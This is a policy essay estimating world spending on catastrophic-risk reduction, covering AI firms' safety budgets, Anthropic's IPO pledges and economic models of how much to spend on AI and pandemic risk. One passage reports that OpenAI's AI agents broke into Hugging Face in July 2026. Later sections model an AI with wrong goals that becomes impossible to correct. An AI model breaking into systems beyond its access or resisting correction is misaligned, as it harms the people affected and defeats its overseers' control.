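AI companies have announced several large sums for safety, but few of them are cash for research on catastrophic risks. The exception is a small joint fund for outside safety researchers that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late 2023. It totals a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Some of that came from philanthropists, including Tallinn.

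The bigger announcements mostly promise access to the companies' products. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI commits $1 billion to helping essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, through subsidised use of its models, training and technical support. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies will contribute up to £200 million, or about $270 million, in credits and model access to a British laboratory for AI and biosecurity. The British government is putting in £100 million.

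Credits are hard to compare with grants. Credits for $1 million of model access save a laboratory $1 million if it would otherwise have bought that access. They may cost the company much less, because the price includes profit and the cost of developing the model. If the laboratory would not have bought the access, even the amount it saves is unclear. The world total below leaves out both commitments for this reason and because neither has a yearly amount.

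The companies' largest contribution is probably the work of their own safety researchers. Outsiders estimate its cost by multiplying the number of researchers by a typical salary and doubling the result to cover taxes, offices, computing and other overheads. One calculation for 2023 assumed 5–20 safety researchers each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 10–40 at Anthropic and 5–15 at the start-up Conjecture, at a cost of $300,000–$600,000 per person. The total came to about $32 million a year.

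The doubling is a weak point. It is based on the tax returns of two non-profits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. Using the higher ratio for every company would raise the estimate to about $53 million, and a company that runs experiments on its largest models might have an even higher ratio.

The staff numbers are also badly out of date. That calculation was based on Anthropic having 164 employees, and it now has about 5,300. If its safety teams had grown at the same rate, it would have 320 to 1,300 safety researchers. The teams have probably grown more slowly, since a company with many customers also needs sales staff and engineers. A cautious estimate for all the leading companies might be a total of 300 to 1,000 researchers, costing $1–2 million each, including computing. That gives $0.3–2 billion a year, but both ends of the range are based on assumptions, and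 the true figure could fall outside it.

Researchers also disagree about which company work counts as safety work. Training a chatbot on human ratings of its answers began partly as safety research, and it then helped make chatbots good enough to sell. An estimate of what companies do beyond their commercial needs would exclude much of this work, but a count of the people working on the problem would include it.

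On any of these estimates, safety is a small part of the industry's spending. The highest, $2 billion, is about 2.5 per cent of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Worldwide investment in AI runs to trillions of dollars, and $0.3–2 billion is between 0.03 and 0.2 per cent of a single trillion.

### The pledges around Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing could greatly increase the money available for all kinds of charity. The company sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic, its staff and its founders have together promised charity shares worth nearly $250 billion at that price.

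| Pledge | Value at $83 a share | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares but set no timetable for giving |
| Employees' gifts and company matching | $66 billion | Most employees must wait until spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Not legally binding; founders may have to wait until November 2027 |

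The Public Benefit Fund holds 5 per cent of Anthropic, and the board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a giving scheme. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving staff give, and one for every share that newer staff give.

The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, but *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's listing documents call these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much they will give each time, or who will receive it. Employees who put shares in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity, get tax relief immediately but do not have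 to pay out a minimum amount each year.

All three sums change with the share price. The first two were worth about $156 billion when the shares traded near $95 on their first day, but $144 billion two trading days later, when the shares closed at $87.64. The $12 billion drop is more than ten times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Much of the money will go to other causes. Anthropic's recent gifts include $50 million for charities around San Francisco, $200 million for studying AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a scheme that places young workers in non-profits. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending. Groups working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

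Forecasts of total charitable giving from AI wealth run to $37–40 billion a year. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together have about $370 billion for charity. Giving away 10 per cent of that a year would come to $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, spoke of "$40-ish billion" in Ben Smith's interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), but he was rounding Ransohoff's figure, so his forecast isn't independent evidence.

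If a tenth of this money went to reducing catastrophic risk, it would add $3.7–4 billion a year, or a little over 0.003 per cent of GWP, and roughly double the world's targeted spending. A tenth is a reasonable assumption, since the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million for AI resilience is 13 per cent of the $1 billion it approved this year. Coefficient gives a far larger share to AI and biosecurity, but new donors may not do the same.

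The assumption that donors will give away 10 per cent of their wealth every year is much bolder. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion in eight months is a rate of $1.5 billion a year, or about 0.9 per cent of its assets at the end of 2025. If every AI donor gave at that rate, they would give only $3.3 billion a year from their $370 billion, and a tenth of that would be about 0.0003 per cent of GWP. The foundation is new and may speed up, as it plans to invest $25 billion in resilience and disease research over the coming years. But giving money away takes staff, and Coefficient Giving already reports that it is short of people rather than funds.

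### Dependence on a few donors and on AI wealth

The field has long depended on one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna, who could change their minds or run into financial trouble. Coefficient, which they fund, accounts for about three-quarters of the 2025 total in the table of donors. It gave over $1 billion across all causes that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that more than $200 million of this came from other donors, which means the couple still provided up to four-fifths.

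New donors would reduce this dependence, but so much of their wealth is in AI shares that funding would come to depend on AI companies' valuations. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A crash could cut safety groups' budgets just when the groups were most needed. Older donors have some exposure too. Macroscopic invested early in Anthropic, as did Moskovitz and Tuna, although the couple moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

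The harm a crash would do depends on its cause. If share prices fell because AI progress had stalled, safety groups would have less money but perhaps also less urgent work. It would be worse if high interest rates or a shortage of credit caused the fall while the companies kept building more capable systems. Donors can protect themselves by selling shares early and investing the money elsewhere. Anthropic's founders and staff cannot do much of this until the restrictions on selling end, and the OpenAI Foundation would have to sell part of its stake in the company it controls.

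Conflicts of interest are a separate worry. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help investigate. Coefficient, Redwood's main funder, had given it about $36 million the previous November. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Facebook shares, so the investigators did not depend on OpenAI for funding. But Coefficient's founders were early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival. A group that depended on donations from Anthropic's staff would face a more direct conflict if it had to investigate Anthropic.

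Berger replied that somebody has to pay for this work before governments are ready. He told Smith that building safeguards for AI is "a really natural role for philanthropy" because governments move more slowly, and that companies should not regulate themselves. He said government AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that experts trained with philanthropic money could later work for regulators. He also rejected the idea that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation".

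This is a good argument for preferring philanthropy to no outside scrutiny, and the Hugging Face investigation supports it. It is a weaker argument for relying on AI wealth, since it would apply equally to donors who made their money in banking or shipping. Who controls the money also matters. An Anthropic employee's gift belongs to the recipient once it arrives, but the Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so a group that criticised Anthropic would have more reason to fear losing the fund's support.

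### The world total

The totals below combine private spending with the public budgets from the previous section. The low total includes only targeted spending, while the high total also includes broad spending and uses the upper estimate for each private source.

| Source | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and international bodies | $2.1 billion | $35 billion |
| Donors, targeted | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
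| Donors, broad biosecurity | not counted | $0.8 billion |
| AI companies' safety research | $0.3 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | $3.6 billion | $40 billion |
| Share of a $120 trillion GWP | 0.003% | 0.03% |

Government money makes up most of the high count, but private money makes up about 40 per cent of the low one. The private share is even larger for AI. The three government institutes in the narrow count together spend about $105 million a year, and Coefficient's AI payments alone are more than six times that.

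Ord's ceiling of 0.001 per cent would be $1.2 billion today, so the low count is well above it. But spending in 2020, counted the same way, would probably have exceeded the ceiling too, because the count includes $1 billion for preventing nuclear war, and NASA was already spending about $150 million a year on asteroids.

A fairer comparison uses the same items in both years, leaving out nuclear war and the two international epidemic funds. In 2020 the world spent a few hundred million dollars on the remaining items: at most $50 million on AI by Ord's estimate, the $150 million on asteroids, and probably tens of millions on the worst biological risks. In 2026 it spends about $1.9 billion on them, or 0.0016 per cent of GWP. On this measure, spending was far below Ord's ceiling in 2020 and is now above it.

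A stricter definition could bring the figure back down. Technical research made up 37 per cent of Coefficient's 2025 total. If only that share of donors' AI money counted, the $1.9 billion would fall to about $1.2 billion, almost exactly the ceiling. Leaving out asteroids too, as Ord's original wording does, would reduce it to $0.9 billion. So 0.001 per cent is now too low for most reasonable definitions of targeted spending, but still about right for the narrowest.

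The claim that the world spends less than a hundredth as much on existential risk as on ice cream is also out of date. The low count is 6 per cent of the $60 billion people spent on ice cream in 2018, and even the $0.9 billion version of that count is 1.5 per cent. Ord's original comparison still holds, because even the high count of $40 billion, most of it broad spending, is two-thirds of the ice cream total.

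## The case that spending is far too low

The world's targeted spending of about 0.003 per cent of GWP may be far too low even if only people alive today count. A global catastrophe could kill billions, and governments already pay millions of dollars to avoid one expected death on the roads or from pollution. If they paid as much per expected death avoided from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they would probably have to spend many times more on these risks. An economic model of AI risk gives the highest spending figures but seems to leave out most of the cost. A calculation based on the American government's rules gives smaller, more reliable figures.

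### Jones's model of AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safe. His model has one typical person, who lives through a dangerous period and, with luck, enjoys the rest of a normal life afterwards. During the dangerous period this person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. At the end of it, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

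*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consumption, *V* is the value of the life still to come, and β discounts that value because it comes later. Spending on safety means consuming less now in return for a better chance of getting *V*.

The best choice satisfies what economists call a first-order condition:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β × *V*

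The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. If the right side is larger, the person should move another dollar into safety. Each dollar moved slightly raises the left side and lowers the right, until the two are equal.

Jones then rearranges the condition so that *s*, the share of income that goes on safety, depends on three numbers:

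*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. For a quick estimate, Jones sets it at 0.01, a low value at which doubling the budget would reduce a 1 per cent risk only to about 0.993 per cent. He takes the risk to be 1 per cent and values a life at $10 million, about 180 times the $56,000 the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so he concludes it could be worth spending at least 1.8 per cent of GDP.

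The full model lets effectiveness change with the amount spent. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of money could remove more than half. The danger comes after ten years, when someone who is 40 today would have 30 years left to live instead of 40. With a small discount, those remaining years are worth about 120 years of consumption. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

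On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones also changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending each year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
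| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |

When safety work is more effective, the best budget falls from 15.8 to 12.5 per cent, because removing most of the risk takes less money.

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a starting risk between 0 and 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs, but zero in a third, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. When Jones let the starting risk go as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent.

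The March 2025 working paper's baseline result of 15.8 per cent and its average of 8.1 per cent are easy to confuse. Its conclusion describes the baseline assumptions but then gives the average, "more than 8%", as the result. In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones claims only that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. For the United States, 1 per cent of GDP is over $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), a Stanford article in which Jones repeats the average of slightly more than 8 per cent.

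### An apparent error in the model

These shares seem too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP. By Jones's reckoning, removing all of the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP, which is half a percentage point of risk multiplied by a life worth 120 years of consumption. This budget cannot be optimal, because it costs more than the greatest benefit it could bring. The model appears to include ten years of spending in calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption in calculating the cost.

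With all ten years of cost included, the best budget under the baseline assumptions would be zero. Spending a whole year's GDP would reduce risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only 0.3 of a year's GDP. The first dollars reduce risk more than later ones, but even they return only about 40 cents each.

A higher starting risk would again justify spending. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the first dollar pays for itself once that risk passes about 2.4 per cent. At 5 per cent, the best budget is several per cent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, although they were not estimating the risk for a single decade.

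The case for more spending also holds if the first sums spent are more effective than Jones assumes. His baseline assumes that removing half of the removable risk would take roughly $30 trillion, which is pessimistic for a field that has so far received only a tiny fraction of that sum. If the United States could instead remove a tenth of the removable risk by spending 0.1 per cent of GDP, or about $31 billion, every year for a decade, the benefit would be about six times the cost. Whether the money could achieve that much depends on the available projects, which the model does not assess.

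The quick estimate needs the same correction. Its 1.8 per cent is a share of one year's GDP, so spread over ten years it comes to 0.18 per cent a year. That is still about 60 times the share of output that the world spends on all catastrophic risks together. Jones's broad conclusion that spending is too low may well be right, but his model does not support figures like 8 or 16 per cent of GDP.

### The comparisons with Covid and asteroids

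Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The disease killed about 0.3 per cent of Americans, and the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. Jones argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous. Early in the pandemic, he and two colleagues estimated that society would pay as much as 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the disease altogether, assuming it would otherwise kill 0.44 per cent of people.

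Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 per cent to be the right amount. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, observes in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that Covid was visibly killing people and that the costs of fighting it were well defined. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would buy. People who stayed at home during the pandemic also protected themselves first. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that a country that pays to prevent extinction gets no special protection, because everyone else benefits equally.

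The Covid figures also suggest a much lower price for a life than $10 million. Four per cent of American GDP is about $3,400 per person. If that had bought complete protection from a 0.3 per cent risk of death, the price would have been about $1.1 million per expected death avoided. The real price could be higher or lower, since nobody knows how many deaths the precautions prevented, and most of the people at risk were old. Still, the episode is only weak evidence that Americans would pay $10 million per life to avoid a catastrophe.

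Chevalier finds a similar gap in spending on asteroids, which, like AI, could kill everyone. She assumes that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on planetary defence and has halved the risk. Over ten years, that would save about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. Her estimate counts any strike on the United States by a city-killing asteroid as killing the whole population. Excluding those smaller strikes would raise the cost per life to about $1.2 million, still far below the benchmark.

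Chevalier considers two explanations for these low prices. Governments may underspend on asteroids too, or people may care less about extinction than the sum of the individual deaths would imply. The second is hard to reconcile with a 2023 Pew survey she cites, in which only 9 per cent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. People could also think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, as Parfit did. Jones's method does not address this possibility, because it only adds up what individuals would pay to protect themselves.

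### What American cost-benefit rules imply

Since the Reagan administration, American agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They count only American lives and choose figures that make spending look less attractive.

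They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next century, they take Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war, which combine to a risk of about 17 per cent. Spread evenly over the century, this is 1.85 per cent per decade. A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in every nine people, so the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Ord's estimates are open to serious doubt, but the argument holds even if only a small part of this risk is real and preventable.

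Shulman and Thornley then put together a package of measures and estimate what it would cost over a decade.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| The Biden administration's pandemic plan, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| A network to check American waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
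| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | about $320 billion |

To be safe, they round the total up to $400 billion, or $40 billion a year. That is about 0.13 per cent of American GDP and roughly equal to the high count of current world spending, including broad spending.

Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 to 1.75 per cent. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the Department of Transportation's lowest value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then suppose that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, and they discount it at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate in the official guidance. The benefit is still $646 billion, or 1.6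 times the cost. About $517 billion of it goes to Americans who are already alive.

Less cautious assumptions make the benefit much larger. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. At the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, that reduction would be worth over $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. These sums leave out foreign lives and smaller disasters. But the assumed reduction in risk is a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend mainly by saying that preventing one catastrophe in a thousand is a modest assumption. On the cautious figures, the package's benefits would fall below its cost if it prevented fewer than about one catastrophe in 1,600.

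A package can also pass the test while some of its parts fail. Biological measures make up 94 per cent of the listed cost, and the benefits of cheap, effective work on AI could outweigh that spending even if it were wasted. But Shulman and Thornley also defend the biological measures separately. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the $30 billion that the biological measures cost. This argument uses the historical frequency of pandemics, so it needs no forecast of an unprecedented disaster. However, the margin is thin, and the one-fifth reduction is again a judgement.

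The evidence is weakest for the remaining two risks, AI and nuclear war, but addressing them would also cost the least. On the same cautious assumptions, their combined $20 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of catastrophe over the decade by 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 32,000. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is a small fraction of Ord's estimate could still expect the money to achieve that easily. This is a strong case for spending a few billion dollars more each year.

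The limit rises when countries share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a project that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would not be worth funding for the United States alone, since the benefit to Americans is only $646 billion on the cautious figures, but a group of countries could find it worthwhile because it would protect all their citizens.

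### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Jones treats the arrival of AI as given. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask whether the benefits of advanced AI would be worth the danger. They imagine a planner choosing between two futures on behalf of all humanity. The economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year without advanced AI and might grow by 30 per cent with it, but the AI could have the wrong goals and kill everyone at once.

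If *W*₀ is the value of the slow, safe future and *W*ₐ is the value of the fast one if all goes well, the planner will accept an extinction risk *p* as long as (1 − *p*) × *W*ₐ is at least *W*₀. The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − *W*₀/*W*ₐ. This limit depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

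| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The table uses a discount rate of 3 per cent and growth of 30 per cent. When the coefficient is 1, extra wealth always adds something worth having, so the planner would accept nearly even odds of extinction for very fast growth. When it is above 1, consumption alone can only make life so good, and people who are already comfortable have little to gain from becoming vastly richer. At 1.5, the fast future is only about 0.28 per cent better than the slow one, so even a small chance of losing everything outweighs the gain. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most studies of individual behaviour. Their text gives the figure for 1.5 as 0.0028 per cent, but their table has 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.

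In another scenario, a system starts with good goals but later turns out to be impossible to correct. If extinction comes 50 years after AI takes control, the planner with a coefficient of 1.5 accepts a risk of about 1.2 per cent, because people would first enjoy half a century of rapid growth.

Growiec and Prettner find that the planner "would be willing to pay high amounts to prevent extinction risk". This holds even when the coefficient is 1 or less and the planner would gamble on AI, because the planner then values a successful future so highly that making it more likely is worth a great deal. They conclude that the world invests alarmingly little in AI safety. But willingness to pay is only an upper limit on how much to spend. A planner who would give up a tenth of the world's income to remove the risk should still spend nothing if no project would reduce it. The model also leaves out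 cures and longer lives, which could make advanced AI worth more risk.

### Why the sums do not add up across catastrophes

If the world should spend a large part of its income on preventing an AI catastrophe, and similar amounts on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, the total could exceed its income. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a project can be worthwhile on its own and still be a mistake when combined with others.

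In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a known future date unless somebody prevents them. If only one existed, people would give up as much as 33 per cent of their consumption, now and at the future date, to prevent it. When both exist, they would give up 40 per cent to prevent either one, because the other will leave them poor and poor people value extra consumption more. But they would give up only 60 per cent to prevent both, rather than 80, because the first sacrifice leaves them with less and so makes a second hurt more.

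Suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35 per cent. Each project looks worthwhile by itself, since 35 is less than 40. But once people have paid to prevent one, they would give up only 33 per cent of what remains to prevent the other, so the second project is not worth its cost. Preventing exactly one is best, although preventing both is better than preventing neither.

Martin and Pindyck construct an example with three catastrophes in which one project has by far the highest ratio of benefit to cost, yet the best policy is to carry out only the other two. Tackling threats in order, worst first, can therefore lead to the wrong choice. They also apply the method to seven real threats, including a deadly virus, climate change and nuclear terrorism. A chart in Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* shows how the set worth preventing depends on how risk-averse and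 patient society is.

This matters for budgets as large as Jones's. If it were right to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on AI risk, nobody could calculate the right sums for pandemics and nuclear war separately and then add them. But spending 0.003 per cent of GWP, or the 0.13 per cent of American GDP in Shulman and Thornley's package, leaves people almost as rich as before, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis works well enough.

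Risks of death also interact differently from the losses of income in Martin and Pindyck's example. Preventing an AI catastrophe is worth less if a pandemic is likely to kill the same people a few years later. Jones suggests including other dangers through the discount β, since they make the people saved by AI safety less likely to live to enjoy the benefit. He expects the effect to be minor for risks as small as those in Ord's list.

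### Counting future people

All these calculations support more spending once future people count. Jones tries a very limited version, counting only one future generation the same size as today's population. His baseline then rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP, and his average across simulations from 8.1 to 18.4 per cent. The apparent error affects these figures too, but with the cost corrected, this version still justifies spending 2 to 3 per cent of GDP a year at a starting risk of only 1 per cent.

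Like Parfit, Bostrom and Ord count everyone who could have come later, not just one generation. There could be an enormous number of these people, their lives would probably be good, and a future with more good lives is better. If so, losing that future would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future. A project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 present lives and a million future lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the present lives are worth $56 billion and the future lives $7 trillion. If the project lowered the risk by one in 10,000, the future lives would be worth $700 trillion, or almost six years of the world's output. These sums are undiscounted, as Ord thinks they should be.

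Shulman and Thornley think this argument justifies too much to be a basis for government policy. Many people do not believe it would be a terrible loss if future generations never existed. A government that did believe this would have reason to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, whose residents would live permanently cut off from the world so they could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. It might also hold back useful technologies because of very small dangers. Voters would soon remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley also see moral objections to imposing a policy on people who reject it.

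They also argue that little would be lost by keeping to cost-benefit analysis, because it would already justify funding most of the best projects, and each further project would reduce the risk by less. In their illustration, an engineered germ has a 10 per cent chance of starting to spread this decade and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and an early-warning network would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

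The example shows how returns could diminish, but its numbers are invented. If the cheap projects turned out to be weak and only very expensive ones worked, ignoring future people would lead to a much higher risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also gives more weight to preventing nuclear war than a policy focused on the distant future would, because on Ord's estimates a full-scale nuclear war is about fifty times as likely as one that causes an existential catastrophe.

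Some projects do almost nothing for people alive today. A refuge might save only a few thousand people in a catastrophe, but they could be enough for humanity to recover. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay to help future generations, just as some American agencies already count what people will pay to help others. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, the annual budget would be $1.65 billion.

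That willingness might grow. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they described a future much better than the present.

Ord disagrees with part of this. He thinks many moral views, including those based on what people owe the past, imply that a generation should make a special effort to avoid being the one that ends humanity. He also doubts that cost-benefit analysis persuades voters or politicians, even if it persuades civil servants. But campaigners could accept Shulman and Thornley's limit on what governments should fund and still appeal to the future when arguing for that funding.

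## The case that the shortfall is small or unproven

Someone can accept every budget figure and still doubt that the world should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. The risks may be smaller than Ord thinks, or surviving this century may do less to secure the future than he hopes. Economic growth may make the world safer without extra spending, or the probabilities may be so uncertain that the money would do more good elsewhere. These arguments weaken the case for spending 1 per cent or more of world output. They are weaker objections to proposals to spend a few billion dollars a year on reducing the risks from AI and nuclear war. Even on low forecasts of those risks, such spending could pay for itself by removing less than 1 per cent of the risk.

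### Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of essays that leading estimates of existential risk are too high. His best example is Ord's estimate of a one-in-thirty chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) reviews Ord's evidence and finds hardly any argument for so high a number.

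Ord lists dangerous germs that have escaped from laboratories and concludes that even the most secure laboratories are not safe enough for a germ as bad as the 1918 flu. Thorstad answers that a repeat of 1918 would come nowhere near ending civilisation. In 2014 the American government commissioned a thousand-page report on experiments that make germs more dangerous. It does not mention existential risk, and the largest death toll it models is 80 million.

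Ord also describes the Soviet germ weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox. Thorstad quotes a weapons expert who believes that the programme never produced anything that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord's example of people who might want to kill everyone is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that made nerve gas but failed to turn anthrax into a weapon. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. He adds that even if it did, Ord needed to show that such a group could soon have the means to do so.

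A reader of Thorstad's essay pointed out that Ord's estimate runs to the end of the century. Amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and nobody can have direct evidence about it yet. That is fair, but it shows only that the risk could be high, not that it is one in thirty. People who know how to build such a germ also have good reason to keep the details secret, which may explain why the published arguments are thin. But sceptics cannot check unpublished arguments, and Thorstad is right that Ord's figure has no public derivation.

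The more recent *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert thought that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams at solving problems in virology. But such an epidemic could be far smaller than Covid-19, which killed at least 7 million people without threatening humanity's survival.

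### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected estimates from many people instead of one author. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and offered them money for persuading one another.

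The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors.

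| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | XPT experts: extinction by 2100 | XPT superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Ord's figures cover more than extinction, so they should be somewhat higher. But that cannot explain why his estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters'. For nuclear war, however, the experts' estimate is higher than Ord's.

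There are reasons to distrust both groups. Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that only seven biological experts answered the final survey on engineered pathogens. The original fourteen included eight graduate students. About 42 per cent of all the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

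The superforecasters had earned their title on questions that resolved within about two years. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the two groups had been almost equally accurate on them. That accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk.

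Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that AI made on four tests, and the experts had given 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance. Low estimates of the danger deserve less trust if they depended on slow progress, though a person can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right that AI will not kill everyone.

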